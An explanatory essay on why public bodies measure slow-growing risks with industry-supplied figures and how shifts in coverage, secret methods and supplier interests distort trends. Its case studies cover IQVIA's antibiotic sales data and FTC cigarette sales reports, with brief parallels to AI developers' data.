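# Dependence on industry-supplied data for tracking risk trends

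## Why public bodies measure risks with the industry's own figures

Governments, health agencies and researchers follow many slow-growing risks by counting the things that cause them, such as antibiotics sold, greenhouse gases emitted, cigarettes sold and computing power used to train AI models. A risk trend is the change in such a quantity over years. Some trends track a cause of harm, as antibiotic sales do for drug-resistant infections, while others track the harm itself, as a yearly count of serious AI incidents does. In most of these fields, the numbers come from the firms whose products create the risk. Public bodies rarely have a second full count to check them against, so the published trend depends on how many firms are included, how fully they report, and whether either changes over time.

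### Who holds the record

Public bodies depend on industry figures because firms keep records to run their businesses, and usually nobody else is in a position to collect the same information. A wholesaler invoices each box of tablets, a power station meters its fuel, and an AI company's servers log each request to a model. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how American regulators obtain information, notes that a government can study earthquakes, hurricanes and the spread of disease as easily as a company can. When a production process causes the harm, the firm has the advantage because it runs its own tests, receives complaints from customers and workers, and owns the plant. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about the health risks of vinyl chloride emissions, decades before government did.

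AI developers are in much the same position. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes logs and other traces from deployed systems as the primary source on how a system behaves and how people use it. The developer or the business running the system holds those logs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but policymakers often do not. Systems that developers use only inside the company are even harder to monitor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

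The first obstacle for a public body that wants its own figures is cost. When David Kessler headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he wanted to establish that manufacturers had added extra nicotine to cigarettes. Staff at an agency laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, working almost around the clock, then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have been a source of the added nicotine. Neither effort produced anything useful, and Kessler soon found much better information inside the industry. Coglianese and colleagues, who describe the episode, conclude that government should try to reproduce what firms already know only as a last resort, because doing so nearly always costs more or takes longer, and is often impossible. Tracking a trend is more expensive than studying the make-up of a product, as the FDA did, because the agency has to repeat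 the measurement in the same way every year.

Agencies' legal power to demand data is also patchy. An American agency can compel disclosure only where Congress has authorised it to, and the FDA had no general subpoena power to use in its tobacco rulemaking. An agency with this power must still know what to ask for, because firms that comply with a subpoena rarely volunteer more than the precise information requested. Firms can also contest a subpoena through several stages of administrative and judicial review. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out a further problem with internal AI systems. A regulator normally settles whether an activity falls within its jurisdiction before demanding information about it, and it cannot do so if nobody outside the company knows that the activity exists.

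### Four routes to the public

Public bodies and researchers can buy industry figures from data vendors, companies that collect sales records from an industry and sell access to them. The National Academies' *Innovations in Federal Statistics* (2017) reports that the Economic Research Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture, has bought shop-scanner data from the vendors Nielsen and IRI for its food research. According to its *Methodology*, the research organisation One Health Trust gets its international figures on antibiotic use from IQVIA, a vendor that projects national totals from samples of sales, using an algorithm whose details it withholds. Buying data requires no new law and no goodwill from individual manufacturers, but the vendor sets the price and decides what the buyer may see.

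A legal duty to report takes the decision away from the firm. Some duties are ongoing: large emitters have reported their own emissions under the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, and laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". An authority may also issue a compulsory order, which legally requires a named company to hand over specified data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the usual reasoning for a duty: AI companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do, and they might be reluctant to disclose serious events if they had the choice. Reports made under a duty can still be inaccurate, and they leave out firms and events below the threshold set in the law.

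Companies can publish their own figures without a law requiring it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does so in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures and gives the company's own values for them: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In other fields, firms have shared data with public agencies under agreements that differ in what the agency receives. The National Academies cite Telefónica in Mexico, which analysed its own call records to see whether health alerts had reduced people's movements and then passed the findings to public agencies. In Estonia, a specialist company, Positium, uses phone operators' records to produce travel statistics for the statistical office. In 2017 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was negotiating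 to receive payroll data directly from some large companies and extract the figures itself. Holding the payroll files would let the Bureau recompute a doubtful number instead of having to trust a company's analysis, as agencies must with Telefónica's findings.

Companies have ordinary reasons to withhold information, including liability if data leak and the chance that a competitor will build a profitable product on what they release. Their choice also depends on what other companies do. Coglianese and colleagues describe this as a game between two firms, each of which can stay silent or reveal what it knows to a regulator. Both do best when both stay silent, because information that helps the regulator can lead to stricter rules for the whole sector. But if one firm is going to reveal, the other does better to reveal too. Each firm therefore stays silent as long as it expects the other to,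 and keeping this up takes almost no effort. The silence is more likely to break when the firms' interests diverge, for instance when one can control a risk more cheaply than its rivals and would gain from regulation.

Two AI developers played out something like the second half of that game in late 2026, although they were addressing the public and not a regulator. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that labs "rarely share this kind of data".

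The remaining route is the independent estimate, which outsiders make from evidence that the firm did not choose to supply for that purpose. Economists have estimated the output of poor or war-torn countries from the brightness of their lights in satellite images. This method is useful where official statistics are missing but adds very little where they are good. In AI, the research group Epoch AI has estimated that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. An outsider's estimate is not independent in this sense if it relies on evidence the firm chose to provide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, drew on evidence that Anthropic had let METR see, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.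 The public sees the evidence behind such an assessment only if the firm voluntarily discloses it.

### Wrong levels and wrong trends

Whichever route a figure takes, one relation connects it with the quantity that matters:

R = c × k × X

Here X is the true amount and R is the reported amount. Coverage, c, is the share of the true total that comes from the firms, shops or sites in the data. The reporting ratio, k, is the reported amount divided by the true amount among those covered. A factory missing from the register lowers c. If a factory on the register reports nine tonnes for every ten it emits, its own ratio is 0.9. Double counting can push k above 1. For an independent estimate, k stands for the error in the independent estimator's method.

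Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln R = ln c + ln k + ln X, and so for small yearly changes

growth of R ≈ growth of c + growth of k + growth of X.

Suppose that the data cover 60% of an industry and that the covered firms report 80% of what they sell. The reported figure, R, is then 48% of actual sales, X, so treating R as the total understates sales by more than half. But if both percentages stay constant, R grows exactly as fast as X. When sales rise from 100 to 163, the reported figure rises from 48 to about 78, which is also an increase of 63%.

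A bias that changes over time distorts the trend. In the next example, the true amount grows by 5% a year for ten years and every covered firm reports honestly and in full, but coverage falls from 90% to 55%.

| | Start | After ten years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True amount, X | 100 | 162.9 | +63% |
| Coverage, c | 90% | 55% | −39% |
| Reporting ratio, k | 1 | 1 | none |
| Reported amount, R | 90 | 89.6 | −0.5% |

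The published series, R, is flat because coverage, c, has fallen by about 4.8% a year, almost exactly enough to cancel the growth in risk. R would also be flat if the risk had stopped growing and coverage had held steady, so it is impossible to distinguish the two cases from R alone. Someone who knew c for each year could divide R by it to recover the true trend, which is why the number of firms in a dataset can matter as much as the total they report.

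The error can also run the other way. If coverage rose from 55% to 90% while X stayed constant, R would rise by about 64% with no change in the risk. Slow trends are the most vulnerable to this error because a small drift in coverage can mask them. Growth of 2% a year would disappear from R if coverage fell from 90% to 74% over a decade.

Biased figures can still show a trend accurately if the bias stays constant, so it matters whether errors do repeat from year to year. *Good Practice Guidance and Uncertainty Management in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2001), from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, put the uncertainty in a developed country's emissions for a single year at around 20%, mostly because of gases other than carbon dioxide. It suggested that the uncertainty in the trend between years could fall to a few percent, because a method that overestimates a source one year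 may well overestimate it the next. The panel called this evidence preliminary, and it came from an analysis of only the British inventory. If a country's mix of fuels, plants or farming shifts towards sources that the method measures badly, the error changes and less of it cancels out, so the trend becomes more uncertain.

Crime statistics have relied on the same assumption. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet assumed a constant ratio between recorded and unrecorded crimes, an idea later known as the "constant ratio law" (Haverkamp 2020). If the ratio is constant, official records give the right trend in crime however many offences they miss, but it is impossible to tell from the records alone whether the ratio is constant.

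Google Flu Trends shows why a second count is useful. Google designed it to predict the influenza reports of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and at first its predictions were good. By early 2013 it was predicting nearly twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC counted, so k, as used above, had risen from about 1 to almost 2. Outsiders could tell because the CDC had kept collecting its own figures.

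### What can go wrong with dependence

Industry data are attractive because they are often more detailed than public surveys, arrive sooner, and save the public the cost of a separate collection. In a UN survey of national statistical offices, cited by the National Academies, 88% of those in OECD countries were interested in large new data sources for faster statistics and 63% for lower costs. The payroll company ADP, for example, publishes a monthly estimate of American employment ahead of the official one. Its payrolls include nearly 20% of private-sector workers, but its partner Moody's Analytics adjusts the data to match the official series, so the estimate still depends on public data.

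Where no such anchor exists, dependence on the industry can fail in four ways:

- Coverage shifts. Firms, shops or sites enter and leave the data, and the reported total moves even if the true amount does not.
- The method is secret. Outsiders who cannot see how a vendor or firm produced its figure cannot distinguish a change in the method from a change in the world.
- The supplier has an interest in the result. A firm that expects stricter rules gains from a low figure, a firm that wants to impress investors may gain from a high one, and k can drift as those incentives change.
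- Access ends. A supplier may stop providing the data, or raise the price once it is clear that the agency has no other source, and the series then breaks off or continues on a different basis.

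## Antibiotic sales figures bought from a commercial vendor

Bacteria develop resistance faster when people take more antibiotics, so health agencies want to know how much each country uses and whether use is growing. Doses taken are hard to count, so most international studies count sales instead. They usually get the figures from IQVIA, whose MIDAS database estimates medicine sales by country. For *Global antibiotic consumption and usage in humans, 2000–18*, Browne, Chipeta and colleagues (2021) searched for earlier estimates of worldwide antibiotic use and found five. The four from the previous ten years relied entirely on MIDAS. Researchers have since compared IQVIA's figures with public records in Belgium and France and found close agreement, but in many poorer countries there is little to compare them with.

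### From a sample of sales to a national rate

IQVIA collects data every month from a sample of pharmacies and other outlets, according to *Global trends in antibiotic consumption during 2016–2023 and future projections through 2030* (Klein, Impalli and colleagues, 2024). One Health Trust adds that the sample covers both manufacturers' direct sales and sales through wholesalers. IQVIA then scales the sample up to a national total with a secret algorithm, which uses separate factors for each region, each distribution channel, and the hospital and retail sectors.

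Scaling up corrects for incomplete coverage only while the vendor's estimate of its coverage is right. Xponent, another IQVIA database, covers more than 70% of the prescriptions that American pharmacies fill, and IQVIA weights the records to represent all of them. Suppose a vendor's sampled pharmacies fill 70% of prescriptions, so it divides their total by 0.7. A new chain outside the sample then takes some of their business, and their share falls to 60%. If the vendor still divides by 0.7, its national figure will be 14% too low, and the series will dip even though people are taking as many antibiotics as before. IQVIA presumably updates its scaling factors to prevent this, but a researcher who sees a sudden change in one country's figures cannot check whether the factors changed too.

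MIDAS gives researchers the estimated weight of each active ingredient sold. Adding up these weights would be misleading, because a day's dose of one drug can weigh several times as much as a day's dose of another. Researchers therefore convert the weights to defined daily doses (DDDs), the World Health Organization's assumed average daily doses for an adult. They then divide by the population in thousands and by the number of days to get DDDs per 1,000 inhabitants per day.

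Suppose a country of one million people buys 1,000 kg of oral amoxicillin in a year. WHO's defined daily dose (DDD) for this drug is 1.5 g.

1. 1,000 kg is 1,000,000 g, and 1,000,000 ÷ 1.5 = 666,667 DDDs.
2. 666,667 ÷ 365 = 1,826 DDDs per day.
3. One million people make 1,000 groups of 1,000, so the rate is 1,826 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.8 DDDs per 1,000 inhabitants per day.

The country bought enough amoxicillin for about 1.8 people in every 1,000 to take a standard adult dose every day of the year. Children take smaller doses, so the rate understates how many people took the drug in a country with a young population.

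WHO sometimes changes the DDD itself. In 2019 it raised the value for oral amoxicillin from 1 g to 1.5 g, along with the values for several other antibiotics. At the old value, the same 1,000 kg would have given a rate of 2.7 instead of 1.8. Browne and colleagues calculated that high-income countries used 20.6 DDDs per 1,000 people per day in 2018 by the new values and 24.4 by the old ones. They found no such difference in poorer countries, perhaps because people there use relatively more of other kinds of antibiotic. Joining an older published series to a newer one will create a false drop in 2019, which researchers can avoid by applying one set of values to every year.

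WHO has set no DDD for a few drugs. Lim, Pauwels and colleagues (2026), in *Using oral and parenteral formulation of AWaRe antibiotics as a proxy estimate*, filled these gaps with recommended doses from manufacturers and medical guidelines. They could then convert about 97% of the records in their MIDAS data.

IQVIA has also changed the units in which it supplies the data. Browne and colleagues received figures for 2000 to 2013 in "standard units", meaning single pills, capsules or ampoules, and figures for 2014 to 2018 in kilograms. One Health Trust had no figures in kilograms for 2000 to 2004, so it estimated them from the average weight per unit in 2005 to 2015. This works if pills kept the same strength. If they were weaker in the early years, the method overstates early use and understates later growth.

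### Estimates for 2016 to 2023

Klein and colleagues estimated antibiotic use in 67 countries from 2016 to 2023. Total use rose by 16.3%, from 29.5 to 34.3 billion DDDs. Because the population also grew, the rate rose more slowly, by 10.6%, from 13.7 to 15.2 DDDs per 1,000 people per day. The rate in the median country rose by only 1.7%, so a minority of large or fast-growing markets accounted for much of the overall increase.

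Antibiotic use per person rose by 18.6% in middle-income countries and fell by 4.9% in high-income ones. In high-income countries it dropped by 17.8% in 2020, when measures against COVID-19 also reduced the spread of other infections, and by 2023 it had not quite returned to its earlier level. The largest rises were in Thailand, from 12.7 to 28.3 DDDs per 1,000 people per day, and Vietnam, from 25.6 to 54.0. A doubling in seven years could be real growth or could partly reflect a change in IQVIA's sample or scaling factors.

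To estimate worldwide use, the researchers assigned each country missing from MIDAS the average use per person of the countries with data in the same income group. Low-income countries had no group of their own, so they received the average for lower-middle-income countries. This gave a world total of 49.3 billion DDDs in 2023. The difference between that total and the use measured in countries with data is extrapolated.

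| Billion DDDs | 2016 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 countries with data | 29.5 | 34.3 | +16% |
| All other countries, extrapolated | 11.3 | 15.0 | +33% |
| World | 40.8 | 49.3 | +21% |

Countries without data account for 30% of world antibiotic use in 2023 and 44% of its growth since 2016. Use in these countries grew twice as fast as in countries with data. Some of this difference reflects fast population growth in poor countries, but the rest depends on the assumption that their use per person followed the trend for their income group.

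The published rates and extrapolated world total imply that the roughly 1.8 billion people in these countries used about 23 DDDs per 1,000 people per day in 2023, compared with an average of 15.2 in the countries with data. It would be surprising if people in the missing countries, many of them very poor, used about 50% more. Part of the difference probably comes from China, whose incomplete data lower the measured average.

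### A forecast that was 21 billion doses too high

In earlier work with MIDAS data up to 2015, Klein's group forecast that the world would use 70.3 billion DDDs in 2023. The new estimate was 49.3 billion, or 30% lower. Klein and colleagues explain that the forecast assumed increasing annual growth rates and that the pandemic interrupted growth. They note that the new estimate was only slightly above another of their forecasts, in which countries converged on a global median. They conclude that the pandemic makes it difficult to tell whether a decade of efforts to curb antibiotic use has worked.

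The change in WHO's units probably also explains some of the gap. The earlier study, published before the 2019 revision, put world use at 42.3 billion DDDs in 2015. The new one uses the 2023 values and puts it at 40.8 billion in 2016. Unless use fell that year, which would be odd in the middle of a long rise, the two figures are on different scales. Some of the shortfall between forecast and estimate would then exist only because the same amount of drug now counts as fewer DDDs.

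The new forecast is 75.1 billion DDDs in 2030, with a range of 60.2 to 90.1 billion. This requires growth of about 6% a year, close to the rate in the failed forecast and more than twice the rate of the previous seven years. The researchers assumed that each country's future growth would lie between its rate for 2016 to 2019 and its rate for 2020 to 2023. The second period starts at the bottom of the pandemic slump, so for many countries its growth rate reflects recovery, which the forecast extends to 2030. The range reflects only uncertainty about growth rates, not errors in the sales data or in the extrapolation to missing countries.

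### Missing sectors and missing countries

Of the 67 countries in the study, only 39 had data for both hospitals and retail pharmacies. Another 27, including India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Mexico, had only retail data, and China had only hospital data. India and China, where MIDAS recorded just one sector each, together have about 2.8 billion people, close to half the population the data nominally cover.

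A missing sector distorts the trend if patients move between sectors. If more people in China bought antibiotics from retail pharmacies instead of hospitals, the Chinese figure would fall even if total use stayed the same. In India, the same shift would look like growth in use.

The split between sectors also affects the conversion to doses, because some drugs have one DDD for tablets and another for injections. Klein and colleagues assumed that hospitals gave all their antibiotics by injection and that retail pharmacies sold only oral ones. Lim and colleagues compared MIDAS sales for 2019 with a one-day survey of prescriptions to hospital inpatients in eight countries. In the British hospitals surveyed, patients received about as much of WHO's first-choice antibiotics by mouth as by injection, so the assumption was plainly wrong there. But inpatients accounted for less than 7% of all oral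 antibiotics in each of the eight countries, so the error in most national totals is probably small. China may be an exception, because all of its data in the Klein study came from hospitals. If these sales included tablets for outpatients, the researchers will have used the wrong DDD to convert them.

Poor countries are almost absent from the data, which cover 39 high-income, 17 upper-middle-income and 11 lower-middle-income countries. Two of these "countries" are regional groups. Central America combines six countries and West Africa combines twelve, from Senegal to the Republic of the Congo. Some of the poorest countries in the data, such as Chad and Niger, appear only as part of the West African figure, so readers cannot see their separate trends.

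Even where IQVIA has data, the data cover only formal sales. Browne and colleagues warn that informal markets could account for a considerable share of antibiotic sales in low- and middle-income countries, and that the hospital data they received for India excluded public hospitals. One Health Trust adds that the data for some countries leave out supermarkets or government supply. When a government closes unlicensed sellers and their customers go to registered pharmacies, recorded sales rise, so the data would show antibiotic use growing while the country was bringing it under better control.

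### The licence and the role of GSK

The Klein study includes a statement that its findings rest partly on data "obtained under license" from IQVIA and are not necessarily IQVIA's views. The same statement discloses that GSK, a drug company that sells antibiotics and vaccines, calculated the defined daily doses (DDDs) from IQVIA's volume data. The methods section describes the conversion without mentioning who did it. Two authors were GSK employees, and a third worked for GSK when the project began and later moved to the vaccine maker Moderna.

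One company supplied the sales estimates, and GSK, which has products in the market, converted them into the unit the study reports. However, according to the paper's list of contributions, the GSK and Moderna authors took part in the research but did not design the study, analyse the data or write the text. The researchers also published their DDDs for each country and the dose values they took from outside WHO's index. An outsider could repeat the conversion with the sales figures in kilograms, but getting those figures requires a licence.

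It is not obvious which result would suit GSK. A steep rise in antibiotic use strengthens the case for restricting antibiotic sales, but also for vaccines, which the paper recommends to prevent infections. Nothing in the study suggests that GSK altered the figures. The conversion is simple arithmetic, and a competing licence-holder could fairly easily find a distortion large enough to change the trend.

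### Comparisons with insurance records

Belgium normally monitors antibiotic use with reimbursement records from its public health insurer. These records arrive late and leave out any product the insurer does not pay for. *Monitoring community antibiotic consumption in Belgium* (Damian, Bonacini and colleagues, 2025) compared these records with IQVIA's retail data on use outside hospitals from 2013 to 2022. The reimbursement figures were 2% below IQVIA's in 2013 and 9% below in 2022. Most of the widening came from one class of antibiotics, the quinolones. Without quinolones, the gap stayed between 2% and 4%.

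The two sources show different trends because the gap between them widened. IQVIA's figures fell by about 10%, from 22.89 to 20.50 DDDs per 1,000 people per day. The public reimbursement figures started 2% below IQVIA's and ended 9% below, so they must have fallen by about 17%. The drift was probably in the reimbursement figures, because they leave out quinolones that patients pay for themselves. Anyone who assumed the reimbursement figures were correct would have concluded that IQVIA's data were becoming less accurate.

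*Monitoring outpatient antibiotic utilization using reimbursement and retail sales data* (2021) compared IQVIA's Xponent database with French national health insurance records for 2012 to 2017. The data covered about 377 million purchases of antibiotics outside hospitals, amounting to nearly 3.4 billion defined daily doses (DDDs). IQVIA's estimates were higher than the insurance figures by 3.3% in DDDs and 3.5% in number of purchases. The difference stayed below 5% for most age groups, drugs and regions, but it was larger for fosfomycin and in three regions, and it peaked every July and August.

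The monthly figures from the two sources had a correlation of at least 0.992 in every subgroup except one region. This doesn't establish that they agree on slow trends, because antibiotic use rises each winter and falls each summer, and two series that follow the same seasons will correlate strongly even if one drifts by a percent or so a year. The researchers also tested agreement more directly by modelling the two series over time. They found high consistency overall, but the series diverged significantly at some dates.

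Together the two studies are good evidence that IQVIA's levels are accurate to within a few percent in well-documented markets. It is harder to say whether this holds elsewhere, because Belgium and France have public insurers that record most antibiotic purchases, and their pharmacies probably also keep better records for IQVIA. The two sources in each comparison also overlap, since the same pharmacy sale can enter both IQVIA's sample and the insurer's files. Neither would include antibiotics sold at market stalls, so the two sources could agree perfectly and still undercount sales.

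### Drug companies' data on resistance

Drug companies also collect data on resistance itself, by gathering bacteria from hospitals around the world and testing whether antibiotics still work against them. *Investigating the feasibility and potential of combining industry AMR monitoring systems* (Rahbé, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2024) merged data from six of these programmes and compared the result with the public part of GLASS, the surveillance system through which WHO collects national data on resistance and antibiotic use.

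The company data covered 18 years, 85 countries and 412 species of bacteria, compared with 4 years, 71 countries and 8 species in GLASS. The researchers compared the proportion of samples that were resistant wherever both sources had a figure for the same bacterium, antibiotic, country and year. For three common bacteria, *E. coli*, *K. pneumoniae* and *S. aureus*, at least 65% of the company figures were within 0.1 of the GLASS figure. The researchers found no systematic bias towards resistance in the company data.

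The absence of bias is the more important result, because a company might have a reason to make its own drug look effective. Individual figures agreed less closely. A difference of 0.1 means ten percentage points, so if the GLASS figure for resistance were 20%, a company figure from 10% to 30% would count as close. Up to a third of the comparisons fell outside even this margin. Resistance that rose by one point a year would take a decade to move outside it, so the test is weak evidence of whether the company data would show such a rise on time.

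It was also unclear how the companies had chosen which patients' bacteria to test. If a programme moved from ordinary wards to intensive care units, where resistant infections are more common, measured resistance would rise even if nothing had changed in the country as a whole. GLASS has selection problems too, because its data depend on which hospitals test and report, so a disagreement between GLASS and the companies' data does not show which is wrong.

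### Adding surveys and public data to sales

Browne and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on MIDAS by combining IQVIA data for 76 countries and territories with WHO figures from 65 countries for 2015 and 2016, European surveillance data from 27 countries, and published studies from Samoa and Kenya. They estimated hospital use statistically for the 24 IQVIA countries with no hospital data. The result covered 47 of 69 high-income countries and 65 of 135 low- and middle-income ones.

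Their most unusual source was household surveys, which are independent of the drug industry. In 209 surveys covering 284,045 children in 101 countries, interviewers had asked carers whether a child under five had recently had symptoms of a chest infection and whether the child had received antibiotics. The researchers used the answers to map how often sick children received antibiotics in each poorer country. They then used this map and measures such as the numbers of doctors and hospital beds to predict total antibiotic use where sales data were missing.

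The world used an estimated 40.2 billion defined daily doses (DDDs) of antibiotics in 2018. The estimated rate of use rose by 46% between 2000 and 2018, from 9.8 to 14.3 DDDs per 1,000 people per day. It rose by 76% in low- and middle-income countries but hardly changed in rich countries. For 2015, the estimated total was 38.3 billion DDDs, about 9% below the 42.3 billion that Klein's group had reached from MIDAS alone. The new DDD values explain part of that difference.

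The combination made the largest difference in the countries that MIDAS leaves out. Each of 204 countries got its own estimate instead of an income-group average, and the poorer ones also got a margin of error. Use in sub-Saharan Africa was estimated at 11.8 DDDs per 1,000 people per day in 2018, with a range of 9.2 to 15.2. That is about half the rate that Klein and colleagues' extrapolation implies for the missing countries in 2023. The years and countries differ, but the comparison suggests that extrapolating from MIDAS may overstate use in the poorest places.

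Carers answering the surveys may not know whether a medicine was an antibiotic, and the researchers had to assume that use varied in the same way among adults as among small children. The estimates are also only partly independent of IQVIA, because the model used the surveys to help predict consumption but was trained on sales and government consumption figures, many of them from IQVIA. An error common to all the MIDAS countries would therefore carry over into the estimates for countries without data.

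### How far government data have come

Governments supply the figures on antibiotic use in GLASS, which has collected them every year since 2021. WHO's *Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) report* (2025) gives results for 2022 from 60 countries and territories, which used 16.6 billion DDDs that year. They have 1.74 billion inhabitants, or 22% of the world's population, compared with about 6.2 billion inhabitants in the countries Klein and colleagues studied. Thirty-two of the 60 are in Europe, and only 3 of 45 countries and territories in the Americas took part.

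By the end of 2023, 90 countries and territories had enrolled in the system, up from 36 in 2021, and WHO had published at least one year of data for 67 of them. After an update in September 2025, 98 were enrolled and 73 had validated data, according to AMR Insights' *Updated WHO dashboard offers new insights on antimicrobial resistance and use* (2025). But eight countries that had reported before sent nothing in 2023. Under a 2024 United Nations declaration, all WHO members are supposed to report good national data by 2030. In a survey of 183 countries, described in WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), just over half said they had systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance.

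The number of countries with published antibiotic data rose from 36 for 2016 to 60 for 2022, so a fair estimate of the trend has to compare the same countries in both years.

It also has to check that each country kept the same kind of source. For 2022, 22 countries reported sales by wholesalers and distributors, 17 reported what pharmacies dispensed or insurers paid for, and 15 reported imports and local production. The other six used a mixture. WHO's *GLASS guide on use of national data on antimicrobial use* (2025) explains how these differ:

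- Import and production records often cover the whole country, but they count medicines that go to waste, sit in a warehouse until the next year or leave the country again. They may also include antibiotics for animals, which some countries track under separate reporting laws.
- Wholesale records are closer to actual use, but the total is too low if some wholesalers do not report.
- Dispensing and insurance records are closest to what patients take. They are expensive to assemble, and they miss antibiotics sold without a prescription.

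If a country switched from import records to dispensing records, its data would improve, but the figures from before and after the switch would not be directly comparable. WHO does check each submission against earlier years, and it had excluded seven countries' data because of poor quality.

Even in its present state, GLASS provides a useful check on the extrapolation from MIDAS. In the 13 lower-middle-income countries with data for 2022, the median rate was 25.5 DDDs per 1,000 people per day, so 23 would be a reasonable guess for a missing country in that group. In the four low-income countries, the median was 10, although two of them reported less than 90% of their use. Klein and colleagues treated low-income countries as lower-middle-income, which could therefore have more than doubled the estimate for them.

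### Price and terms of access

Researchers still use MIDAS for worldwide comparisons. A July 2026 study in *The Lancet Public Health* estimated how many antibiotics each country needs to treat its infections. It used MIDAS data to compare need with actual use in 67 countries, as The Pioneer's *Almost all countries overuse antibiotics, contributing to drug resistance* (2026) reported. The study concluded that 72% of these countries used more antibiotics than expected. The comparison left out most of the countries where people may be getting too few antibiotics.

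IQVIA publishes its conditions for academic access but not its prices. Researchers send a proposal and a CV to the IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm, which judges proposals partly on likely impact, method and the investigators' qualifications. Approved researchers can get special academic pricing. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Research Support*, the institute may recommend changes to a study's design. The institute's *Research Data Request Form* adds that researchers must sign a data use agreement and may have to pay third-party licence fees. IQVIA tells them the cost in advance, but an outsider cannot find out the price of a ten-year series or whether it has risen.

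IQVIA knows its data better than anyone else, so its advice on study design can be helpful, but that advice also gives the company a say in which questions researchers use the data to answer. A study intended to expose errors in MIDAS would need approval from the company that sells it. The Belgian and French comparisons show that such studies do happen, at least in countries with good public records.

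The set of countries changes from one study to the next. Klein and colleagues covered 67 countries from 2016 to 2023, and Browne and colleagues covered 76 from 2000 to 2018. *Global trends in antibiotic expenditure* covered spending in 62 countries from 2013 to 2023. A study of gender inequality and antibiotic use covered 70 from 2000 to 2022, according to AMR Insights' *Gender inequality and antibiotic consumption* (2026). Comparing totals across these studies therefore mixes changes in coverage with changes in use. Only someone with a licence for the whole period could rebuild a series with the same countries throughout.

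### IQVIA's case for its data

*National Ownership of Antibiotic Access and Use*, a white paper by IQVIA staff and academic co-authors, sets out the company's case. Mora-Brito, Freeman and Sharland present MIDAS as one consistent view of the medicines market in 94 countries, covering public and private sources. They report a median market coverage of 97% for the 87 countries in their analysis of pharmacy sales. They also argue that GLASS has limited global coverage and that many governments report from a single type of source, which may differ between countries and over time.

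The argument about consistency is strong. A vendor that sells the same product to drug companies every quarter has a commercial reason to keep its method stable and its figures timely. Its customers also know their own sales, so they would notice a large error. WHO, by contrast, has to accept whatever records a government can obtain, and its guide lists among the obstacles that records can be costly and their owners reluctant to share them.

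The 97% figure is less informative. It is a median, so half the countries have lower coverage, and the white paper does not report how low coverage goes, whether it has changed over the years, or how much of a country's antibiotic use happens outside the market that IQVIA measures. Mora-Brito and colleagues acknowledge that MIDAS captures only one element of antibiotic use and that uneven coverage may limit comparisons between regions.

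The most useful addition IQVIA could make would be a yearly record, for each country, of the share of sales its sample covers and any change in its method. Researchers could then tell whether a doubling like Vietnam's came with a change in the sample. The record would not need to reveal what any pharmacy or manufacturer sold.

IQVIA is instead exploring wider sharing of the MIDAS data themselves, including with WHO. That could fill many of the gaps in GLASS, which already lets governments use figures from market research companies. But if governments begin to submit IQVIA's numbers as their own, agreement between GLASS and MIDAS will no longer be evidence that either is right.

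## Tobacco sales figures from company reports, tax records and shop scanners

Three sets of records show how many cigarettes Americans buy. The largest manufacturers report their sales to a federal agency under oath, manufacturers file returns with the tax authorities, and data vendors collect scanner records from shops. All three originate with companies that make or sell tobacco, but they reach the public separately, so researchers can compare them. The cigarette figures agree closely. Sales of vapes and nicotine pouches are much harder to track, because the federal tax records leave them out and the latest sworn reports cover only 2021 and 2022.

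### Sworn reports to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has published reports on cigarette sales and advertising since 1967, with sales figures going back to 1963. Each year, it uses its powers under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order the parent companies of the largest manufacturers to supply the data. The FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) is based on data from Altria Group, ITG Holdings USA, Reynolds American and Vector Group.

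The FTC's *Order to File Special Report* for 2020 requires a company to report the number of cigarettes it sold in the United States that year, net of returns, with a separate entry for every variety that has its own bar code. The company must also report the dollar value of those sales, the number of cigarettes it gave away, and its spending on each kind of advertising and promotion. An official who prepared the answers from the company's books, or supervised the work, must swear to them. If the company cannot answer a question in full, it must explain why.

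The four companies sold 173.5 billion cigarettes in 2022, down 8.8% from 190.2 billion in 2021 and down 73% from the peak of 636.5 billion in 1981. Sales rose 0.4% in 2020, from 202.9 to 203.7 billion. The FTC called this the first increase in two decades, which is true only if the count includes free cigarettes. The number sold also rose in 2004, from 360.5 to 361.3 billion, but the companies gave away 5 billion fewer, so the combined total fell. The FTC did not ask about free cigarettes for years before 2001, and it notes that some companies may have counted them as sales in those years.

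Figures reported under oath can still contain mistakes. For years, some companies reported spending on T-shirts, caps and other items carrying cigarette brands, although a 1998 settlement with state attorneys general had banned them from distributing such items. The FTC attributes this to misunderstandings. It removed the category from its tables for those years and moved the amounts to other categories on the companies' instructions. Companies also reported promotions in adults-only venues as entertainment even when nobody was performing, and the FTC cannot separate the two in its older data. These errors affected the breakdown of marketing spending. The number of cigarettes sold is easier to define, and the FTC reports no similar corrections to it.

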